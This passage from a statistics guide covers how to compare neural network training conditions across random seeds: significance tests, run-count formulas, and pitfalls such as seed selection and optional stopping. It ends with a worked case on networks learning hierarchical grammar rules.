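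$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{n_1}{k}\binom{n_0}{K-k}}{\binom{n_1+n_0}{K}}$$

The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of the observed split and of every other split that is equally likely or less likely. If 8 of 10 runs have the property with the feature and 2 of 10 have it without, the p-value is 0.023. If the split is 3 of 3 against 0 of 3, the p-value is 0.10.

Fisher's test can detect a difference that average scores don't show. Two of Choi and colleagues' procedures had similar average scores, but one failed in 12 of 59 runs and the other in none. The test gives a p-value of about 0.0003 for that difference.

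The report should include a confidence interval for each frequency. If none of eight runs has the property, the 95% interval for its true frequency still extends to 37%.

### Comparing whole distributions of outputs

Two runs can have the same accuracy but differ in how strongly they favour their answers. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check whether a run is typical of its training procedure in this respect. For a classifier with two possible answers, the method takes the difference between the two logits on every test image and compares the distribution of these differences with the average distribution over many runs.

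The classic tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves. With thousands of images, it detects differences too small to matter. Banerjee and colleagues therefore calculate a trimming level, the smallest share of a run's outputs they must remove before the test stops finding a difference. This level is low for a typical run.

One study trained 1,600 small image classifiers, used half to build the reference distribution, and combined others into groups by averaging their outputs. Of the groups of three, 77% needed trimming of 5% or less, as did all the groups of 30. The study therefore suggests that representing a training procedure reliably may take at least 30 runs. That number isn't a general rule, because it depends on one small classifier and the choice of 5% as the threshold.

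To compare two training conditions with this method, a researcher could build the reference from one set of baseline runs, calculate trimming levels for new runs in both conditions, and compare the levels with a permutation test. The method would still miss some differences because it ignores which image produced which output. Two networks could be equally confident overall while giving opposite answers to many images.

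### How a contrast can go wrong

#### Dropping failed runs

None of these tests can correct for missing runs. If a feature changes only how often training fails, a researcher who discards the failures will find no difference.

Gaps in the list of seeds or unexplained differences in the number of runs may mean that some runs were left out. A reader can check how much the missing runs matter by giving each one the lowest plausible score and repeating the test.

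#### Selecting seeds after seeing the results

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. According to Picard, many computer vision researchers would consider a gap that large a significant improvement. The range was still 1.27 points across 500 longer runs. On ImageNet, with 50 seeds for each of three pretrained models, the range was about 0.4 to 0.5 points.

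Most seeds gave results close to the average, so the danger is that researchers will try many seeds and keep the best result. The best of ten runs would typically beat Picard's average by 0.35 points. Picard argues that researchers often search this way without meaning to, because every small change they try also gives them a new random draw, and reviewers are more likely to accept the papers with the highest scores. He doesn't measure how much this inflates published results. He also concludes that some seeds are inherently better than others, but Jordan's analysis of CIFAR-10 suggests that most such differences are luck with particular test images.

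Selection can mislead much more when a few runs score far above the rest. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with random rewards, to see what it could learn without being told which answers were right. In one experiment, the best of 16 runs raised accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. The best run shows that an outcome is possible, but not how often training produces it. Mao and colleagues define what a model can reach as an expected score over the randomness of training, yet their abstract compares two checkpoints by their best runs, which reached 8.5% and 55%.

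Choosing the best checkpoint within a run has a similar effect. For some of its experiments, *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* reports the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training, and warns that this favours methods that fluctuate more or are evaluated more times. Choosing the checkpoint on separate data avoids the problem.

A paper that reports a best score without an average, or uses an unusual seed without explanation, may be reporting runs chosen for their high scores. Retraining with new seeds is the best check, because a score that was high by luck will usually fall towards the average.

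#### Adding runs until the difference is significant

Suppose a researcher trains five runs per condition, tests the difference, and adds five more runs to each condition whenever the p-value is above 0.05, for up to five tests in total. If the difference in training has no effect, this procedure produces a false positive about 14% of the time.

Researchers are understandably tempted to use few runs when each one takes a lot of compute. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) looked at reinforcement learning papers from a major 2022 conference. Of the 18 that used a popular set of simulated robots, 11 had only three to five runs per method.

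Mathieu and colleagues propose a permutation test that accounts for repeated looks at the data. The researcher sets the number of runs per batch and the maximum number of runs in advance, and the test uses stricter thresholds to keep the total risk of a false positive at the chosen level. On one robot task, five runs each were enough to distinguish two standard training methods, SAC and PPO. On another, the test reached its limit of 30 runs without finding a difference. The paper describes the two methods as performing equally there, but the test may have lacked the power to detect a difference. With small samples, the guarantee on false positives applies to testing whether the two distributions of results differ, not whether their averages differ.

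Unplanned extra runs are hard to detect in a finished paper. An unusual number of runs, a p-value just under 0.05 and no explanation of when training stopped are reasons to ask whether any were added.

#### Tuning one condition more than the other

Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings for a new training method, with three runs each, and keeps the setting with the best average. Even if the settings make no difference, that average will typically be about 1.1 between-run standard deviations too high. Comparing it with a baseline tried with only one setting would give the new method an advantage due to luck.

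Scoring the chosen setting on new seeds removes any luck that helped it get chosen. But a condition given a larger search may still end up with a better setting, so both conditions also need a similar search. Mathieu and colleagues describe a procedure by Andrew Patterson and colleagues that chooses each method's settings using three runs per setting, then compares the methods using a fixed number of runs. Sellam and colleagues chose the fine-tuning learning rate separately for BERT models pretrained for one million and two million steps, and the best rates differed.

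A common sign of unequal tuning is that a paper describes a hyperparameter search for the new method but default settings for the baseline. Another is that the baseline scores well below what other researchers have reported for it.

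## Choosing the number of runs

The number of runs needed depends on the claim, the size of the effect and the between-run standard deviation. The table gives the number for several common claims. The comparisons assume a two-sided test at a significance threshold of 0.05 with 80% power. Power is the probability that the test detects a real effect of the stated size.

| Claim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
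| The averages differ by two between-run standard deviations | 6 per condition |
| The averages differ by one between-run standard deviation | 17 per condition |
| The averages differ by half a between-run standard deviation | 64 per condition |
| The property appears in 90% of runs in one condition and 50% in the other | 20 per condition |
| The property appears in 70% of runs in one condition and 50% in the other | 93 per condition |
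| At least 90% of runs have the property (95% confidence) | 29, with no exceptions |
| The property sometimes appears, when one run in ten has it (95% chance of seeing it) | 29 |

### A difference in averages

Suppose each condition has $n$ runs and the between-run standard deviation is $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The test finds a significant difference when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed difference varies around the true effect, $\delta$, and 80% of the time it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

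$$\delta = 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\text{so}\quad n = 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

This gives 16 runs per condition for an effect of one standard deviation and 63 for an effect of half a standard deviation. The formula applies when $\sigma$ is known, but researchers usually have to estimate it from the same runs. Adding one run to each condition corrects for this quite well, giving 17 and 64. For 90% power, the constant in the formula rises from 15.7 to 21.

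Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, reports a measured standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per condition, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, but researchers almost never do that many runs to confirm them.

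The same calculation works for the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS, whose accuracy on swapped pairs had a standard deviation of 17 points. If a researcher expects grammar exercises to raise that accuracy by 21 points, the formula gives $15.7 \times (17/21)^2 = 10.3$, or 12 runs per condition with the correction. Detecting a gain of 10 points would take 47 runs per condition, and detecting a gain of 5 points would take 183. These numbers apply to fine-tuning one checkpoint. A claim about pretraining would probably need even more runs, each with its own pretrained model.

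The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) tested how much this assumption matters by simulating thousands of comparisons with differently distributed scores. With 20 runs per condition and an effect of one standard deviation, a t-test had a power of 87% for bell curves and for scores in two clusters, and 88% for scores with a long upper tail. With 10 runs per condition, its power for bell curves was only 56%.

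Colas and colleagues recommend about 100 runs per condition to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, 20 for one standard deviation, and 5 to 10 for two. Their figure of 100 is higher than the 64 above because they tested no number of runs between 50, which gave a power of 69%, and 100, which gave 94%.

They found that false positives are a bigger problem than low power when the scores are unusually distributed. If the scores have a long tail in only one condition, a t-test can find a false difference about 10% of the time instead of 5%. They recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two conditions to have different spreads, and a stricter threshold such as 0.01. A threshold of 0.01 raises the 15.7 in the formula to 23.4.

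They also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per condition, but this seems to reflect their version of the test. With two runs per condition and an effect of half a standard deviation, their version gave a significant result 30% of the time. An exact two-sided permutation test can't give a significant result with so few runs, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/3.

### Paired runs

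Pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between partners' scores, so the number of pairs is

$$n = 15.7\,(1-\rho)\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The correction for small samples adds about two pairs, because each pair supplies only one difference. With a correlation of 0.8, detecting an effect of one standard deviation therefore takes six pairs, instead of the 17 runs per condition needed without pairing.

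The correlation between paired runs has to come from something they actually share. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents with and without memory to find a red ball in a small grid world. He used the same 30 seeds for both kinds of agent and paired the runs that had the same seed. The agents with memory succeeded on 84.0% of test maps (standard deviation 8.7 points), and those without memory succeeded on 58.9% (standard deviation 8.2 points).

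If the paired runs were unrelated, their differences would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8.7^2 + 8.2^2} = 12.0$ points. The sample sizes that Reveron-Fonseca calculates imply a standard deviation of about 11.6, so sharing a seed number barely reduced the variation. A researcher planning a contrast should assume a correlation of zero unless the pairs share something like a pretrained checkpoint, or a pilot has measured the correlation.

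He calculates that detecting a gap of 5 points takes 43 pairs, a gap of 10 takes 11, and a gap of 20 takes 3. The figure of 3 is too low because his formula doesn't correct for small samples. A t-test would need about five pairs, and a two-sided permutation test at least six.

### A difference in frequency

If each run either has the property or lacks it, the frequencies themselves determine the spread. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the frequencies in the two conditions and $\bar p$ their average. The number of runs per condition is

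$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The first square root gives the spread if the feature has no effect, and the second gives the spread if the effect is real. Distinguishing 50% from 90% takes 20 runs per condition, and distinguishing 50% from 70% takes 93. Fisher's exact test is more conservative, so it needs about 25 and 103 runs, respectively.

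When a yes-or-no result comes from applying a cutoff to a noisy score, evaluating each run again may take much less compute than training more runs. Reveron-Fonseca counted an agent as having learned the task if it succeeded on at least 75% of 32 maps at two checkpoints in a row. By this rule, 26 of the 30 agents with memory learned it. When he replayed the same saved checkpoints with new random choices of action, the result changed for 8 of the 30. He estimates that 76% of the variance in the result came from the evaluation.

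Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in this verdict would take 93 pairs of runs with one evaluation each, but 46 with three. The average success rate varied mostly between runs, so three evaluations would reduce the number of pairs needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36.

### Claims about every run and about rare runs

Suppose all $n$ runs have the property. If its true frequency is $p$, this happens with probability $p^n$. The lowest frequency that the result does not rule out, with 95% confidence, is the one for which $p^n = 0.05$:

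$$p_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all with the property | Lower bound on its frequency |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 299 | 99% |

A property found in three out of three runs may therefore still be absent from most runs. By contrast, all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models scored 4% or less on passive sentences, so at least 97% of runs of that procedure should do the same. One exception disproves a claim about every run, but the results may still support a claim about most runs. If 24 of 25 runs have the property, the lower bound on the share of all runs that have it is 82%.

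These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval, such as Mao and colleagues use in their study of random rewards, replaces 0.05 with 0.025.

To find out whether a rare outcome happens at all, a researcher needs enough runs to have a good chance of seeing it. If its frequency is $p$, the chance of at least one case in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. A researcher needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in 10% of runs, and 59 for one that occurs in 5%. With three runs, the chance of seeing the 10% outcome is only 27%.

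### When more test items help more than more runs

More runs can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small test. For a claim about maps in general, the 64 maps in Reveron-Fonseca's test are only a sample. Among agents without memory, the standard deviation was about 6 points between runs but 30 points between maps. The variance formula for runs and items then gives the precision of the average success rate:

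| Runs | Maps | 95% margin of error for new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64 | ±7.9 points |
| 60 | 64 | ±7.6 points |
| Unlimited | 64 | ±7.4 points |
| 30 | 128 | ±5.7 points |

Doubling the number of maps reduces the margin by more than a quarter, while doubling the number of runs barely reduces it. Even with unlimited runs, a margin of 5 points would require 140 maps.

The gap between the two kinds of agent also differs from map to map. Measuring the gap to within 5 points takes 21 pairs of runs if the claim covers only the 64 test maps, and 178 if it covers new maps.

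On HANS, by contrast, adding test pairs would only slightly reduce the number of runs needed. If the test had 100 swapped pairs, an unlimited supply of pairs would reduce the standard deviation only from 17 points to about 16, and detecting a 10-point gain would take about 43 runs per condition instead of 47.

### What three runs can show

With three runs per condition, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three, so the lowest p-value a one-sided permutation test can give is 0.05. The test reaches it only if the researcher chose the direction in advance and every run in the condition predicted to score higher beats every run in the other. For normally distributed scores, this happens 26% of the time when the effect is one standard deviation, 62% when it is two and 89% when it is three. Three runs per condition are therefore suitable only for very large effects.

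Three runs are even worse for estimating the standard deviation, which every plan in this section depends on. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation as a multiple of the estimate, again for bell-shaped scores. The last column shows how many runs per condition a researcher might really need when the estimate suggests 16.

| Runs used for the estimate | True standard deviation, relative to the estimate | Runs per condition really needed |
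|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4 to 620 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 6 to 130 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 7 to 52 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 9 to 34 |

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example of how a small pilot can lead a researcher to plan too few runs. Detecting an effect of 0.9 standard deviations with a one-sided test takes 17 runs per condition. But if the researcher estimates the standard deviation from five runs and gets a value 40% too low, a fairly common error, they will plan only 7.

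They also ran one reinforcement learning program ten times with the same settings on a simulated running robot, and comparing five of the runs with the other five gave a p-value of 0.031. One such result is no surprise with a threshold of 0.05, but when they repeatedly split 42 runs of one method into two random groups, small groups produced false positives more than 5% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, a 2017 paper, reports a lower p-value, 0.0016, for two groups of five runs with identical settings. That figure is hard to interpret because the test seems to have averaged over all of training.

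### Advice from reinforcement learning

Much of the published advice on the number of runs comes from reinforcement learning, where scores vary widely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They then drew smaller samples from these runs to see how much a typical paper's results would change if someone repeated the experiment.

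Papers on these games usually averaged scores over 3 to 5 runs per game and reported the median over the 26 games. Researchers had tended to assume that 20 or 30 runs would be enough for a reliable result, but Agarwal and colleagues estimated that it takes closer to 50 to 100. When they artificially raised one method's scores by 25%, they needed 25 runs to detect the improvement in the median, and when they raised the scores by 10%, they needed 100.

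They recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which is much more stable, because few projects can complete so many runs. To calculate it, the researcher pools the scores from every run on every game, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. They also recommend a confidence interval from a bootstrap that resamples the runs separately for each game. The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

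This advice rests on two assumptions that should be checked before applying it to claims about why networks learn a property. The first is that each game has its own networks. Ten runs on each of 26 games produce 260 separately trained networks, so pooling them adds information. Pooling the results of ten language models across 26 benchmarks does not raise the number of networks above ten.

Using the interquartile mean also assumes that extreme scores are a distraction. In Choi and colleagues' experiment with RoBERTa-large, 12 of 59 runs failed. The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of scores, so it would discard all 12 failures, even though anyone making a claim about reliability needs to explain them.

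Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals to significance tests, partly because people often take "not significant" to mean "no effect". A researcher can also choose the number of runs to get an interval of a given width. For a 95% margin of error $h$ around the difference between two conditions, each condition needs $2 \times 1.96^2(\sigma/h)^2$ runs, or about $7.7(\sigma/h)^2$. A margin of half a standard deviation requires 31 runs per condition.

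### The influence of single training examples

Showing that one training example affects a model takes far more runs, because the effect is usually small and there are many examples to test. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define a training example's influence on a test image as the change in the probability that a newly trained network classifies the image correctly, caused by including the example in the training set. They call this change memorization when the image being classified is the training example itself.

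Measuring a probability with a standard error of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs, or about 100 for a standard error of 0.1. At 100 runs each, removing each of 50,000 examples in turn would take about 5 million runs.

Feldman and Zhang reduced the number of runs they needed by training each network on a random 70% of the data. Each example was in the training data of about 70% of the networks and absent from the rest, so they could use the same runs to estimate the effect of every example. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of two smaller image datasets. Their error bound implies that the estimated effects have standard errors of at most about 0.05 with 2,000 networks and 0.035 with 4,000. These effects are averages over random subsets of the data, so they may differ from the effect of removing an example from the full dataset.

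This was precise enough to find large effects. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. The researchers also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training example raised the chance of correctly classifying a particular test image by at least 0.15. An influence of 0.01 would be too small to detect even with 4,000 networks.

In *How many trained neural networks are needed for influence estimation*, Doubov, Cao and colleagues studied how this method's results change with the number of networks. They concluded that the method needs many networks, but that they could not give an exact number because it depends on the randomness of training and the difficulty of the test example.

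The same approach can save runs in a smaller study. Suppose a researcher suspects that four types of document contribute to the property. If each type is included in a random half of 64 runs, about 32 runs will have it and 32 won't. Testing each type separately against a shared baseline, with 32 runs per group, would take 160 runs. The 64-run design would estimate each type's average effect across mixtures of the others, and the other types would add some variance unless the analysis accounts for them.

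### When only a few runs are affordable

Researchers rarely train large models as many times as these formulas require. For one group of models, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used three to five seeds per size up to 64 million weights, and one to three at 163 million and 431 million. At 7 billion weights, the main designs had three seeds and some comparisons had a single run.

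#### Run a pilot first

A pilot is a small set of runs used to estimate the spread before the main experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten runs. Colas and colleagues advise at least 20, and then more runs in the main experiment than the formula requires. If even ten are too many, the researcher can run a smaller pilot and plan with a value from the upper part of the standard deviation's confidence interval.

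It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter to the claim than for the effect seen in a pilot. In another example, Colas and colleagues ran two methods five times each, found a difference of 1,382 points of reward, and planned the experiment to detect a difference that large. They calculated that ten runs of each method would be enough for a one-sided test, and those runs gave a p-value of 0.0037. But the pilot difference had a standard error of about 745 points, so the true difference could easily have been half as large, and detecting it would have required about four times as many runs.

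A pilot can also help the researcher choose a measure, since the number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread. Final success was the better measure for detecting the gap between Reveron-Fonseca's agents, even though he notes that detecting a 5-point gap takes 43 pairs for final success and only 9 for success averaged over training. The actual gap was 25.1 points in final success and 5.8 points in averaged success. Relative to the spread, the gap in final success was about twice as large.

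#### Add runs in planned batches

A sequential design with fixed batches and a fixed maximum saves runs when the effect is large. The test by Mathieu and colleagues needed only ten runs per method to distinguish SAC from two other training methods on a simulated hopping robot, although the plan allowed up to 30. The researcher still needs the resources for the maximum number of runs, because a small effect may require them all.

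#### Use public models

Some researchers have published many runs of one procedure, including Sellam and colleagues' 25 BERT models and van der Wal and colleagues' ten language models at each of five sizes. These can serve as one side of a contrast. If the conditions have $n_1$ and $n_0$ runs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}}$$

Comparing five new runs with 25 public ones is about as precise as comparing eight runs in each condition. Even unlimited public runs would only raise the precision to that of ten runs in each condition, because there would still be only five new runs.

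The new runs must follow the public procedure exactly, apart from the feature under test. Otherwise, a different software version or slightly different data could produce a difference that the researcher wrongly attributes to the feature. The researcher can retrain one or two models without the feature and check whether their results fall within the public distribution. This would reveal a large mismatch but could miss a small one.

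#### Borrow the spread from smaller models

If a researcher already knows the between-run standard deviation, even one run per condition can give a significant result. If scores are normally distributed, two runs of the same procedure differ by more than $1.96\sqrt{2} = 2.8$ standard deviations only 5% of the time. Tice and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models differed by 14 points, which would be significant if the standard deviation were known to be less than about 5 points. Training several small models on the unfiltered text would give a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

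A standard deviation borrowed from a smaller model may be too low, because larger models may vary more. In Jordan's experiments on MRPC, the standard deviation on the test set was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. A researcher who used BERT-base's figure for BERT-large would call a difference of 2.2 points between two runs significant, even though two runs of the same BERT-large procedure would differ by at least that much about 48% of the time. The shape of the distribution can also change with size, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' addition task. A borrowed standard deviation is more believable if the researcher has measured it at several sizes and found it stable or falling, but a larger model could still fail in ways that no small model did.

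#### Make a narrower claim

Researchers who can't add runs can limit their claims to what the existing runs support. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) compares detectors trained on different images, with four seeds per setting. It reports all four results for each setting and uses its intervals only to describe those results, because four runs are too few to estimate the wider distribution across seeds.

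The number of runs also limits what a null result can show. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) uses three seeds per model and counts a difference as significant if it is more than twice the pooled standard deviation (the combined estimate from both sets of runs). For normally distributed scores, this rule gives a false positive about 7% of the time. The paper states that three seeds can rule out a large effect but cannot show that there is no effect. With three runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 pooled standard deviations on either side of the observed difference. If the two averages are identical and the pooled standard deviation is 3 points, the true effect could still be almost 7 points in either direction.

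## A worked case: why networks learn hierarchical grammar rules

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "can" or "does", to the front. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" Two rules give this result. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, so it depends on how the sentence divides into phrases. The linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules disagree when a clause inside the subject has an auxiliary of its own:

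| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Statement | My walrus that will eat can giggle. |
| Question by the hierarchical rule | Can my walrus that will eat giggle? |
| Question by the linear rule | Will my walrus that eat can giggle? |

Children learn the hierarchical rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they hardly ever hear sentences that rule out the linear one, so people must be born with a preference for rules based on structure. Other researchers dispute both steps of this argument. Researchers can use neural networks to test which features of a learner, or of its input, can produce the preference.

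In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained networks to copy some sentences and turn others into questions. During training, the networks only copied sentences like the one about the eating walrus, so both rules fitted every training question. After training, the networks had to turn sentences of this kind into questions, and each network's score was the share of those questions that began with the main verb's auxiliary. A network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

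### Recurrent networks and attention

The 2018 study used recurrent networks, which update an internal state after each word of input. McCoy and colleagues tested three designs, the simple recurrent network (SRN), the GRU and the LSTM, each with and without attention, which here gives the network access to the input while it produces output. They trained each of these six types 100 times on each of two artificial languages, for a total of 1,200 runs.

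GRUs with attention strongly favoured moving the main auxiliary, while GRUs without it moved the first auxiliary nearly every time. Most LSTMs also moved the first auxiliary, but one LSTM with attention had a nearly perfect hierarchical score. A random sample of three of those 100 runs would include that exception only 3% of the time. McCoy and colleagues add in their later paper on BERT that some types of network favoured the same rule in every run, while other types strongly favoured one rule in some runs and the other rule in the rest.

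Comparing the two languages tests the effect of training data. One used auxiliaries such as "can", which go with any subject. The other used "do" and "does", which must agree with the subject and so give a clue to the sentence's structure. All six network types chose the main auxiliary more often in the language with agreement (p < 0.01 for each). McCoy and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in a plot, but with 100 runs per condition, a difference of about 0.37 between-run standard deviations is enough for a p-value of 0.01. If an effect were that small and the scores followed a bell curve, all three runs in a sample with agreement would beat all three in a sample without it about 10% of the time, compared with 5% if agreement had no effect.

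A high score doesn't prove that a network learned the hierarchical rule, because the score covers only the first word. GRUs with attention produced the whole question correctly 3% of the time. In 24% of their answers, they put the main auxiliary at the front but deleted the other one, as in "Could his newt who giggle could swim?" McCoy and colleagues compared the networks with a study of language learning in which children were never observed making that mistake. The results therefore support only a claim about which auxiliary these networks put first.

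In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), the same team compared two kinds of attention. Location-based attention selects positions in the input without using the words at those positions, while content-based attention uses the words to make the selection. The table gives the median score over 100 runs of each type. The seed changed the initial weights and the order of the examples.

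| Network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The 2018 study used location-based attention, so its GRU result held up in a second set of runs. But the general claim that attention makes networks hierarchical does not hold. Attention had almost no effect on LSTMs, and switching from location-based to content-based attention lowered the GRU score and raised the SRN score.

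The paper reports a range of scores only for SRNs with content-based attention, from 17% to 90%. If the 100 scores are normally distributed, that 73-point range implies a standard deviation of about 15 points. Two runs of this type would then differ by at least 21 points, the difference between the two kinds of attention for SRNs, about 31% of the time. With 100 runs per condition, a 21-point difference is about eight standard errors if both types vary equally, so it clearly exceeds the seed baseline. With three runs per condition, all the content-based runs would score higher than all the location-based ones only about 41% of the time.

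The difference between GRUs with location-based attention and GRUs without attention is much easier to detect. At least half of the runs with attention scored 78% or more, so a sample of three would have at least an 87.5% chance of including a run that scored that high. The runs without attention would almost certainly all score near zero.

McCoy and colleagues also investigated why GRUs and LSTMs differ. A GRU keeps the values in its internal state between −1 and 1, whereas part of an LSTM's state has no limit, which may make it easier to count words and so to follow a rule based on position. Adding a limit to LSTMs with location-based attention raised their median score from 5% to 43%, and removing it from GRUs with the same attention lowered their median from 78% to 54%. The limit seems to explain part of the difference, but the learning rate and network size also affected which rule the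 networks tended to follow, so the results are specific to the settings tested as well as to the architectures.

### Networks built around sentence structure

The 2020 study also tested networks that process a sentence along its grammatical tree, combining words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. When both the reading and the writing half of a GRU followed the correct tree, the median score was 99%, compared with about 1% for an ordinary GRU. These networks also produced 69% of whole questions correctly, while every other type scored close to zero.

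Tree-structured networks receive information that ordinary networks don't, so comparing the two changes both the architecture and the information available. McCoy and colleagues separated these effects with two more sets of 100 runs. An ordinary GRU given the correct structure as brackets in the text had a median of 35%. A tree-structured GRU that followed the same simple branching pattern for every sentence had a median of 5%. The strong preference appeared only when the network's computation followed the correct tree.

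A second task tested whether the preference was specific to questions. The networks had to change past-tense sentences into the present, turning "My zebra by the yaks swam" into "My zebra by the yaks swims". A linear rule would make the verb agree with the nearest noun, giving "swim". The training data again fitted both rules. Tree-structured networks had a median of 94%. None of the ordinary recurrent networks, including the types that had favoured the main auxiliary in questions, had a median above 4%.

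These differences are far too large for seed variation to explain. Three runs per condition would probably have been enough to find them, although we know from the medians only that half the tree-structured runs scored at least 99% on questions. We would have learned much less from three runs about how often a tree-structured network fails.

When the training data included questions that fit only one of the rules, tree-structured and ordinary GRUs both learned that rule perfectly, whichever it was. The architecture therefore affects which rule a network learns when the data fits both, but a tree structure does not force the network to learn the hierarchical rule.

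### A stack in place of a tree

DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, tested a less direct way to encourage hierarchical rules. They gave networks a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first one removed. Programs that analyse grammar often use stacks to track unfinished phrases. Transformers with a nondeterministic stack, which represents many possible analyses of a sentence at once, were the most successful, and they were trained without the correct trees.

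The table compares ordinary transformers with transformers that had one nondeterministic stack, giving the mean and standard deviation across five runs of each type. The last column is the chance, calculated from those figures, that three runs with a stack would all beat three runs without one if the scores were normally distributed.

| Measure | Ordinary transformer | Transformer with stack | Chance that three runs all beat three |
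|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct first word | 64.5% ± 25 | 73.2% ± 15 | 12% |
| Probability of the whole correct question | 0.5% ± 1 | 31.8% ± 19 | 85% |
| Preference for the hierarchical question over the linear one (log ratio) | 1.7 ± 2.1 | 20.5 ± 6.9 | 98% |

The first-word measure is the closest to the one used in the recurrent-network studies, and on it the stack's effect cannot be distinguished from seed variation. Detecting a difference of 8.7 points with that much variation would take about 90 runs per condition. The log ratio compares the probabilities that a network gives to the two complete questions, and on this measure five runs are enough to detect the effect (p ≈ 0.003 by Welch's t-test). Transformers with two nondeterministic stacks averaged a similar 17.7, so the result is unlikely to come from selecting one of several designs that happened to score well.

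The five runs of each type used the same settings, which DuSell and Cotterell chose from ten random combinations by performance on ordinary validation data. The standard deviations therefore exclude any variation that a new search for settings would cause. The preference also did not carry over to the tense task, where every type of network they tested gave the linear answer a higher probability on average.

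### Changing the sentences that networks copy

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the architecture fixed and changed the data. They trained six-layer transformers from scratch with 50 seeds per training set, and the seed changed both the initial weights and the data order. The training sets had the same questions and differed only in the sentences to copy, which were of two kinds. A centre-embedded sentence has a clause between the subject and the main verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In a right-branching sentence, any extra clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

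All the runs answered ordinary test questions perfectly. Without centre-embedded sentences, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. With only centre-embedded sentences to copy, the runs strongly favoured it. Qin and colleagues plot the individual scores and don't state how many runs succeeded, but six out of 50 would have differed significantly from zero out of 50 in Fisher's exact test. The effect therefore exceeds the seed baseline.

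Three runs per condition would probably have shown the correct direction of the effect. None of the 50 runs without centre-embedded sentences succeeded, so the true success rate in that condition is probably below 6%. If 80% of runs with centre-embedded sentences succeed, all three would succeed 51% of the time. Otherwise the researcher would see a mixed result. Even three successes in one condition and none in the other would not be statistically significant.

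The contrast is less clear as an explanation. Networks that copy only right-branching sentences never see a clause attached to the subject, so the withheld questions are unfamiliar as well as ambiguous. McCoy and colleagues had included sentences with such clauses in the copying task in 2018 to avoid this problem. Qin and colleagues' networks learned neither rule when trained on right-branching sentences alone. They scored about 25%, which is what guessing among the four auxiliaries would give.

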